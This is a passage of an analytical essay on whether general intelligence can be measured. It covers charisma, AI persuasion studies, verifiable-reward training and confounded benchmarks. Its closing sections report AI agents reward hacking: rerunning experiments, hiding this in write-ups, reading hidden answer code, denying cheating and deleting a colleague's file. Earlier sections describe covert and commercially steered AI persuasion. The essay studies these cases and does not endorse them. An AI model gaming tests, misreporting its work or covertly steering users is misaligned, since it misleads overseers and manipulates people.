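Their case against a single number depends partly on how weakly different abilities correlate. If abilities correlate strongly, one number can summarise them without losing much information. AI models' rankings on different benchmarks do correlate strongly, which counts somewhat against their view. But people chose those benchmarks, so the correlations show only that one number summarises performance on the kinds of task that people like to test.

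### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people only seem general to themselves. One of his examples was chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves.

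Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it more impressive that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

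Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that real brains have limited memory, time and attention. So even if Hassabis is right about unlimited resources, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good by human standards but poor compared with a computer.

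The two men are mostly talking about different things. Hassabis describes what a brain could learn without practical limits, a standard that a very slow learner might also meet. LeCun describes what people can do within their limits, but the fraction of all possible problems they can solve is a poor measure of this. Most possible sequences have no pattern that a short program could capture, so no learner could do much except memorise them, and people's failure to find patterns in them isn't evidence of specialisation.

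Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing artificial general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and could do useful things that people cannot. They would measure it mainly by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. This is close to Chollet's emphasis on learning, although they criticise him for calling human intelligence general in a limited sense. Their definition requires someone to decide which tasks are important.

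### Arbitrary weights, robust orderings and generality

Critics of neutral measures argue that the weights are arbitrary, that only some orderings of agents are robust, and that generality is an empty idea. These claims need separate answers.

The weights are arbitrary in that mathematics does not determine them. People can still have reasons to prefer some weights, such as a resemblance to the physical world or to the work they want done. Choosing weights also differs from judging an agent. A tester can fix and publish the weights before meeting any agents, then apply the same weights to every agent, so an agent's charm cannot influence the choice. But a tester who already knows the agents can choose weights that favour one of them.

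Some orderings hold across a wide range of weights. An agent that earned 0.95 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second would beat A whatever the weights. Agent C, which earns 0.7 in both, beats both A and B as long as the first environment has between 25% and 75% of the total weight. But if the two program lengths are 3 and 8 bits, the simpler environment has about 97% of the weight. C then scores 0.090 and loses to whichever of A and B does better in the simpler environment. Weights that halve with every bit can therefore favour a specialist over an agent that does well in both environments. If the lengths differed by only one bit, C would win whichever environment was simpler.

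No ordering of agents over all computable environments holds for every choice of weights. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing an environment that leads two agents to a point where they would act differently, then gives one the maximum reward from then on and the other nothing. A tester could put the rewarded agent ahead by giving that environment nearly all the weight. An ordering can therefore be robust only within some range of weights that people consider reasonable.

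The concept of generality still has content. C copes with both environments, while A and B each fail in one, whatever weights a tester chooses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale, but they likewise accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. A tester needs weights to decide whether C is more intelligent than A, but needs only a list of environments and a standard of success to see that C succeeds in more of them.

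## Whether charisma is an ability or a resource

An agent that succeeds in many environments may owe part of its success to something other than intelligence. Money helps almost everywhere that people trade, and charisma helps almost everywhere that they meet. A definition of general intelligence should include charisma if it is an ability like reasoning, but can leave it out if it is a resource like money.

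### Charisma as a product of the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would count charisma as part of intelligence. In his essay *The Power of Intelligence*, he mocks people who say that professional success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". To those who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI would get money, he similarly replies that humans invented both guns and money.

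*Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that many of the most successful people are charismatic politicians, executives or pop stars. But the book uses "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice, not nerds from jocks. Intelligence in this sense includes charisma, even if the behaviour behind it is unconscious. An orator's power to move a crowd to tears therefore counts, and so does a soldier's skill in aiming a rifle.

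One objection is that not everything a brain does is intelligence, since the brain also controls breathing. Yudkowsky could reply that mice breathe too, so breathing isn't part of what separates humans from them. But that reply doesn't cover a crowd weeping at an orator's speech. Human brains produce those tears, and no mouse would cry at a speech, yet nobody thinks weeping makes the crowd intelligent.

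The broad definition suits the book's purpose, which is to warn about what machines might become able to do. Someone who thinks of AI as artificial book learning may not expect it to become good at persuasion. The definition is less useful for comparing two people, such as an engineer and an orator, because someone has to weigh one skill against the other. Comparing humans with mice doesn't require this judgement, since humans are better at both engineering and oratory.

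The argument also covers only part of charisma. A handsome face, a deep voice and a famous surname can all help a person win others over, but none of them is a process in that person's brain.

### Intelligence and power

Critics object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals equates it with power. By that standard, Joseph Stalin was one of the most intelligent people who ever lived, and Richard Trevithick, who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, would rank far below him. Political power depends largely on authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate. Soldiers and officials obey a head of government because they accept the office as legitimate, and they would ignore the same order from a cleverer person who didn't hold that office.

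Power also exaggerates the differences between people. If a thousand equally able politicians compete for one presidency, the winner gets nearly all the power.

Authority can still result from ability. A party official who rose from the bottom spent years judging rivals and winning allies, whereas a king who inherited the throne as a baby did nothing to earn it. The two may have equal power, but only the official's career is evidence of social skill, and it is also evidence of ambition, a willingness to take risks and luck.

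### Why a billion dollars is not intelligence

MichaelA's forum post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* raises the same problem with money. A gift of a billion dollars would help someone achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter's informal definition requires, without making that person more intelligent. The recipient might become more intelligent by spending some of it on courses, but could also just pay other people to get things done. MichaelA groups physical strength, attractiveness, powerful friends and charisma with wealth.

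A commenter replied that having a billion dollars is a state of the world. The money gives someone power in one environment, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure concerns success across many environments, and an agent brings only its reasoning abilities to each. This is correct for the formal measure, which treats possessions as part of the environment.

MichaelA answered that being useful in many environments doesn't distinguish intelligence from money. A billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job or country, between 1900 and 2020. Knowing each US president's birth and death dates would help in far fewer situations, yet people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. MichaelA also doubted that the commenter's reply worked for charisma and strength, because people normally think of these as properties of the person, and in humans they depend on the body just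 as intelligence does.

The commenter responded that Legg and Hutter's measure evaluates learning algorithms. One algorithm can be more charismatic than another, because it has built-in social skills or learns them more easily, but it can't be physically stronger. The commenter conceded that the boundary is less clear when an agent is a physical part of its world. MichaelA accepted that the definition works under these assumptions, but noted that Legg and Hutter had also published the informal version without stating them.

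The commenter has the better argument when it comes to programs, since the same program can run in a different robot with a different bank account. People can't change bodies, but some of their bodily traits can still be separated from their reasoning. A broken arm, for example, makes someone weaker without affecting how they reason. Someone who is persuasive in person can also try to persuade strangers by text under a false name, and any success they have there can't come from their looks or fame.

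### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

MichaelA proposes another distinction. Intelligence helps an agent choose or develop plans that suit its values, as well as carry them out, whereas wealth and charisma mainly help it carry out plans it already has. This matters to MichaelA because some well-meaning people have harmful plans. Greater intelligence may help them change those plans, while more money may only help them do harm faster.

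Suppose two negotiators sell machinery. Half of their customers care mainly about the price and half about the delivery date, and each negotiator can give way on only one of these. The first listens carefully, works out which one the customer cares about and concedes it, so she closes every sale. The second can't tell and makes the right concession only half the time, but he is so good-looking that customers sign anyway, so he closes every sale too. If they negotiate in writing instead, and she reads customers equally well that way, she still closes every sale while he closes half.

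By MichaelA's criterion, the woman's skill is part of intelligence because it determined which offer she made, while the man's looks are not because they only got his offers accepted. People might well call both negotiators charismatic, so the criterion counts some charisma as intelligence and some as a resource, whereas MichaelA groups all of it with wealth.

The line between an ability and a resource is not always clear. Money can buy advisers who make better plans, and customers may tell an attractive negotiator things that they would hide from someone else. MichaelA allows for such cases by saying that these resources help with planning only indirectly. A harder problem is that carrying out a plan involves many smaller choices. A negotiator who has decided to tell a joke still has to pick one, judge the right moment and stop if the customer frowns. Good looks can also be part of an intelligent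 plan. If a negotiator noticed the effect of his looks and insisted on meeting customers in person, he would deserve credit for that decision, but not for being attractive.

### Quick thinking

People have to make small choices quickly during a conversation. *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes two studies by William von Hippel and colleagues with a total of 417 participants. They answered 30 easy questions, such as naming a precious gem, as quickly as they could. In the second study, they also had to locate a dot or identify a pattern. Their friends rated how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were.

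Participants who thought faster seemed more charismatic to their friends, even after the researchers accounted for IQ and personality. The researchers had expected speed to matter less than IQ, but it mattered more. They suggest that quick thinkers can consider more possible replies in the time they have, and can hide an unsuitable first reaction.

Naming a gem doesn't require charm, so these results are evidence that charisma depends partly on a mental ability. But the friends' ratings included quick-wittedness, which may account for some of the link with speed. Listeners may also respond to how fast someone speaks rather than how well they choose their words. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (2025), a review of research on voices, reports that faster speech tends to make speakers seem more knowledgeable. Mental speed did not predict skill at handling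 conflict or interpreting other people's feelings, so a person can be charismatic without being good at these.

### Teaching charisma

If people can learn to be more charismatic, charisma must be at least partly a skill. *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti, 2011) defines charisma as a leader's symbolic influence, based on emotions and ideals. The paper identifies 12 tactics that charismatic leaders use. Nine are verbal, including metaphors, stories, rhetorical questions and expressions of moral conviction. The other three are gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice.

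In the first experiment, 34 middle managers were randomly assigned to charisma training or to a waiting-list control group. Co-workers rated the managers a month before the training and three months after it. In the second experiment, 41 business students gave a speech, learned the charisma tactics and gave the speech again six weeks later. Independent assessors rated both speeches. On average, training raised charisma ratings by 0.62 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained person above about 73% of untrained people.

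The training did not change the managers' faces or jobs, so the improvement came from what they did. The experiment with students is weaker evidence because it had no control group, although the researchers used ratings of general communication skills to adjust for practice. In both cases some of the credit belongs to the teachers, who had worked out which tactics to use, much as Jones and Bergen chose a persona for GPT-4.5.

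Using the tactics well still takes judgement. In its summary of the research, the British Psychological Society warns that inexperienced speakers who overuse them can parody themselves. Later evidence is mixed. FORRT's page on *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, part of an online record of replications, describes a 2026 study by Klüser and colleagues in which leaders again used more of the tactics after training. Followers generally rated them more highly, but the expected relationship did not hold for every outcome.

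The speeches with more of these tactics also received higher ratings for competence. A speaker doesn't become more competent by adding a metaphor, so part of what the students learned was how to seem competent. Antonakis and colleagues also hold that a leader has charisma only once followers have accepted them, so on their account charisma depends on the followers as well as on the leader's own tactics.

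### How people perceive leaders

Ability seems to help people become leaders. Antonakis and colleagues cite several studies in which intelligence and personality predicted leadership. They also cite an analysis of nomination speeches by US presidential candidates from 1916 to 2008. The candidates' use of the verbal tactics helped predict who won, even after accounting for the state of the economy. But the economy also predicted results, so some of a winner's apparent appeal may come from good timing.

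Appearance also affects how charismatic a leader seems. *Charismatic Nonverbal Displays by Leaders Signal Receptivity and Formidability* reports a series of studies, including one of 29 politicians who might have run for president in 2020. Those who seemed receptive or formidable also seemed more charismatic, but seeming authentic made no significant difference. Each participant rated only one trait, so a halo effect in individual judges can't explain the result. A politician can learn to seem receptive, but seeming formidable may depend partly on physical build.

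Manner can also change how intelligent someone seems. In *The Sound of Intellect*, professional recruiters and people playing the role of employers rated job candidates as more competent, thoughtful and intelligent when they heard the candidates' pitches than when they read them. Candidates don't become more intelligent by speaking aloud, so at least one of the two formats must give a misleading impression of how intelligent they are, though hearing a voice may still help a recruiter tell candidates apart.

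### AI against human persuaders

Language models make it possible to study persuasion without looks, voice or rank, because people can talk to a model in writing without knowing it is one. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of persuaders shifted agreement, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

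| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to debaters' speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place. No human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

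The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. People then found it more human but rated its arguments as much weaker, so its persuasiveness evidently hadn't come from sounding human.

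*Just the Facts* (2026) reports similar results for conversations about conspiracy theories. The AI became much less effective when its instructions prevented it from using evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Removing its instruction to persuade, while still letting it supply facts and counterarguments, made no detectable difference.

Writing speed could be considered either an ability or a resource. Producing 37 relevant claims in a conversation takes knowledge and skill as well as speed. But when the AI was limited in speed and length, it had the same knowledge and was no more persuasive than a coached debater. Most of the AI's lead therefore came from speed and length, which a person would also gain from a team of fast-writing assistants.

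Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell when their conversation partner was making things up. Success at persuasion is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning about the subject.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by about 21p. Donations can be checked without asking anyone to score the persuader, but they still depend on human judgement because each is a person's response to the conversation.

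Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The persuaders were also strangers communicating in text, so the results don't show how the AI would compare with a trusted friend or someone charming in person.

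### Open and covert persuasion

A persuader's success depends on the situation even when the persuader has no face or voice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

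In the open conversation, participants discussed the policy because the researchers had arranged for them to. The covert chatbot had to wait for a suitable opening, and people who wanted help with something else may have paid little attention to its arguments. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations. An experiment that supplies willing listeners also doesn't test the ability to get people to listen, which is part of the skill of persuasion.

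Persuasion can work even when it is secret. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI agent, and secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the AI promoted these books, people chose them nearly three times as often. Shoppers have asked for help with a choice they are about to make, and probably care less about which book they get than about their political views.

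Studies disagree about whether telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them makes it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, telling people made no detectable difference to the effect on conspiracy beliefs. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used 60 British policy issues, reports that disclosure reduced persuasion. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages* that people were more open to an opposing view when they thought the message came from an AI rather than a person.

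An agent can also have influence because of its role. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in data analysis an AI agent to work with. For each of several decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On decisions about the analysis, the specialists followed the agent 86% of the time, though only 15% mentioned it when explaining their choices. They may have found its arguments convincing, or simply gone along with it because it was doing the work.

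### What belongs to the agent

An agent can be credited only with the parts of charisma that depend on how it chooses its actions, such as working out what people want, finding the right words, judging the moment and learning from the response. It would keep these abilities in a different body or under a different name. They belong in a definition of general intelligence that covers dealing with people, and the tests of social intelligence by Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo reward them when they help an agent earn more.

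Looks, build and the natural sound of a voice are resources, although using them well takes skill. Status is also a resource, even when it is earned. A trusted doctor's reputation may be evidence of years of good judgement, just as savings can be evidence of hard work. But if a less able doctor took over the practice, patients would keep trusting its name for a while.

An audience's tastes and willingness to listen are part of the environment. An agent can be popular because its one fixed manner happens to suit the people it meets, like the agent in the matching game that always chose left. Testing the agent with different audiences helps to reveal this. A speaker who persuades 80% of students but 20% of farmers with the same speech may just have a style that students like. A speaker who persuades 60% of each group by addressing them differently has probably understood both.

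## Whether success on objective rewards carries over

Looks, fame and humor don't affect whether a program accepts a proof. When a program sets every reward, nobody can attribute a high score to a judge's taste. But the score shows only that the agent reached certain outcomes under certain conditions. Treating it as evidence of general intelligence assumes that the agent would also succeed under other conditions, including at work that no program can check.

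### Rewards that raters cannot cap

The main case for objective rewards comes from David Silver and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough* with others. In a 2025 essay on learning from experience, they criticise training language models on people's ratings of their answers. A rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits a model to strategies raters can recognise, because it gets no extra reward for one that is better than they realise.

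Suppose a chess program gives up its queen to force checkmate nine moves later. A rater who can't see that far ahead marks the move as a blunder, and the program learns to avoid it. If the program is instead rewarded for winning, it learns to play the move more often. Consensus scoring in the original MSCEIT, a test of emotional intelligence, had the same limitation as the rater, because it scored answers by how well they agreed with other people's and so couldn't reward someone for seeing what those people missed.

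Silver has also argued that human writing is not enough to learn from. In a talk reported by Physics World, he said that supplying existing human knowledge does not answer how AI "can learn for itself to solve problems".

Silver and Sutton want rewards grounded in consequences, but such rewards are not always objective. They would accept a report from someone who has eaten a cake, but not a rating from someone who has only read the recipe. The eater's report still depends on taste, just as donations in the persuasion experiments depended on people's responses. Someone also has to choose which consequence to reward. If a fitness coach were rewarded for a lower reading on a heart-rate monitor, a drug that slows the heart would earn the reward without making anyone fitter.

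### Training on verifiable rewards

Developers already train language models on objective rewards, using a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It starts with a model that can write plausible solutions and typically works like this:

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with known solutions or coding tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, choosing its words partly at random so that the attempts differ.
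3. The program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training method compares each reward with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all eight were right, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

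The program usually checks only the final answer. If two mistakes in an attempt cancel out, training makes both more likely, along with everything else in the attempt.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training raised a model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to judge the model, because the model might have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

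### Gains outside mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models trained to reason, and found that for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other areas. They then trained copies of a single model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well on other kinds of task, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost general ability. But many of the other tasks, such as science questions and coding, also had checkable answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about tasks that have none.

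Training may also make a model more reliable without teaching it anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Raising the 1% to 60% is a large practical gain, but the model could already solve the problem. These results come from early reasoning models and do not set a limit for later ones.

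Developers can train models on tasks without a single right answer by having a language model mark each attempt against a checklist. Gunjal and colleagues (2025) report improvements from this approach on medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. However, the approach again relies on a judge, and the people who write the checklist decide what a good answer contains.

### The grass-and-sand experiment

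Two agents can earn full reward for different reasons. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, put agents in a T-shaped maze with a floor of either grass or sand and a reward pill at the end of one arm. Each attempt ended when the agent reached the end of either arm.

Agent A trained only in mazes where sand meant the pill was on the left and grass meant it was on the right. Agent B trained in mazes with all four combinations of floor and location. In tests with A's usual pairings, each agent found the pill about 99% of the time.

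The researchers then placed the pill at random, regardless of the floor. B still found it 99.6% of the time. A found it 54% of the time when it was on the left and 47% when it was on the right. When the researchers varied the floor instead, A's choice of arm depended almost entirely on the floor, while B went left and right about equally often.

The difference between watching an agent and intervening can be written as a formula. Let *do*(pill left) mean that the experimenter puts the pill on the left, regardless of the floor. The probability that the agent then goes left is

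P(left | *do*(pill left)) = P(left | sand, pill left) × P(sand) + P(left | grass, pill left) × P(grass)

For an agent that always follows the floor, this is 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2. In the usual mazes, the pill is on the left whenever the floor is sand, so an observer who watches only those mazes sees the same agent find it every time.

The reward depended only on whether the agent reached the pill, and no judge was involved. The floor was still a confounding factor, because it helped A and made no difference to B. Pfungst discovered how the horse Clever Hans got his answers in a similar way, by testing him with questioners who didn't know the right number.

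A's success rate depends on the mix of mazes. A finds the pill in about 90% of mazes if 90% have the usual pairing, and in about half if only half do. A test that draws on a wide range of environments should include other pairings and reveal the difference, which a developer will miss if they test an agent only on the kind of problem it trained on.

Déletang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with memory. One agent may remember a cue internally, while another uses its position in the maze as a reminder. Both can succeed, and an analyst can tell them apart only by changing something partway through an attempt.

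### People and Q-learning on one scale

A wide range of environments does not guarantee a valid score either. For a master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave the same test to 20 people (doctoral students, researchers and professors) and to Q-learning, the simple learning method that Legg and Veness also tested. Each person moved through seven small worlds of three to nine cells, in which one character dropped rewards and another dropped punishments. Both characters repeated a fixed pattern of moves. The whole test took 350 moves, or about 20 minutes.

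On a scale from −1 to 1, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant. An agent moving at random would score 0 on average.

The reward followed a rule, and Insa Cabrera took care to keep other influences out of the test. The symbols had no obvious meaning, so the harmful character was not shown as a skull, for example. The screen did not show the running total of rewards, because a low total might discourage some people and spur others on.

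The two kinds of agent still faced different difficulties. Q-learning received a code listing the characters in each cell, and its two settings were the best of 400 combinations, each tried in 1,000 sessions. The people had to work out what the symbols meant, and several said that the coloured cells distracted them. Most did not understand how the worlds worked until about halfway through the test. But the people could carry lessons from one world to the next, and they were probably more able than the general population.

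People and Q-learning both scored lower in more complex worlds. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people, so the scores did reflect something about the difficulty of the tasks. But Insa Cabrera concluded that the test could not put people and programs on one scale, because it had failed to show that people are more intelligent than Q-learning.

This conclusion relies on a human judgement about which agent is more intelligent, although the test was meant to avoid such judgements. Legg and Hutter had allowed that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Someone who trusted their definition completely could accept the result, but there was plenty of evidence against doing so. For example, the people filled in a questionnaire about their strategies after the test, and Q-learning could not have read it. Equal scores may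 accurately reflect performance in these worlds, but they do not support a conclusion about general intelligence.

Insa Cabrera mainly blames the way the test generated its worlds. The test favoured simple programs, which made it very unlikely that a world would reward cooperation or knowledge built up over earlier tasks. The thesis recommends giving more weight to worlds that reward these, but someone would again have to decide which abilities matter.

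### ARC-AGI-3 and the test software

Current AI models also need software to connect them to a test. A language model produces text, so this software has to describe the situation to it, record earlier moves and turn its text into actions. The software is part of the agent's setting.

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's original puzzles, is a set of small interactive games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The model scored 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software.

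Mowshowitz reports elsewhere that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard software. Fable therefore leads when both models use the same software, but Astra has the highest score overall, with software adapted for it. The standard software may suit one model better than the other. Adapted software can show more of what a model can do, but some of the credit may then belong to whoever adapted it. A fair comparison of the models at their best would also give Fable software adapted for it.

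Legg faced the same choice when he discussed Stephen Hawking's wheelchair and talking computer. An interface that lets an agent perceive and act does not solve the task for it. But if the software also suggested which moves to try, it would do part of the work the test is supposed to measure.

### Proofs, freelance projects and a new training method

Mathematics provides the best evidence that training on objective rewards can take AI beyond what people already know. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a well-known logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Many researchers had relied on the hypothesis, but no rater's prior opinion could have affected the check.

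The same month, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that a committee of outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, but it does not assess whether the theorem is interesting, whether the explanation is clear or who deserves the credit.

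The Remote Labor Index tests work that people have to judge. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The evaluators compare finished work, so an agent's pleasant manner cannot sway them, but the score still depends on their standards.

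Epoch AI also gave agents some of its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models met an average of 65% of requirements based on the standards Epoch AI expects of people. In February, AI had failed all of the tasks that a researcher there tried to hand over. The two sets of tasks differed, so the results do not measure how much the models improved.

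Another of Epoch AI's tests combined an objective score with open-ended work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had to come up with ideas, run experiments and interpret the results. The researchers compared the outcomes with a recent method designed by people, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

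GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its technique made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after accounting for the extra time and excluding improvements that broke the terms of the task. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training did better but still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

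| Test | What determines the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | Rules of the games | Fable 5.2: 79%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted software | Rules of the games | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% |
| Remote Labor Index | People comparing finished work | Fable 5.2: 41.3% |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Requirements based on human standards | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 65% |
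| Inventing a training method | Measured gain relative to a human method | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% |

The percentages come from different models and measure different things. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is a share of whole projects, whereas the 65% on Epoch AI's staff tasks includes credit for partly finished work. The table therefore cannot show that freelance projects are harder than staff tasks. However, the lowest result comes from a test with a measurable outcome, so models can score low even when success is measured objectively.

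### Reward obtained by cheating

Both models in the training-method test also inflated their scores by rerunning nearly identical experiments. As with private testing on Chatbot Arena, the extra attempts made a useless technique more likely to look good by chance. Owen and Bye found that both models had recognised this problem and rerun the experiments anyway. Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing.

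Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that its measured ability depended heavily on how the testers treated the cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

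Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success and 50% if it counts as failure. Leaving out the 20 tasks gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. None of these figures is clearly right, because the agent might have solved some of the 20 tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated.

Cheating can take ability. An agent needs technical skill to find and read hidden source code, much as Clever Hans had to watch closely to read a questioner's posture. Legg and Hutter's formula counts a reward however the agent obtained it, but success at finding the answer file is little evidence of whether an agent can write a working program.

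Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of attempts in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for its Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, which met the stated goal but caused damage that any colleague would have avoided.

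These rates describe how agents behaved in Gray Swan's scenarios and cannot be used to correct scores on other tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. Most of the models did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

An agent's social environment also affects whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

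The habit of cheating carried over to a different problem, where agents had no teammates' work to copy. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Success on an objective reward can therefore carry over to another task even when the intended skill does not.

Training can have a similar effect. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

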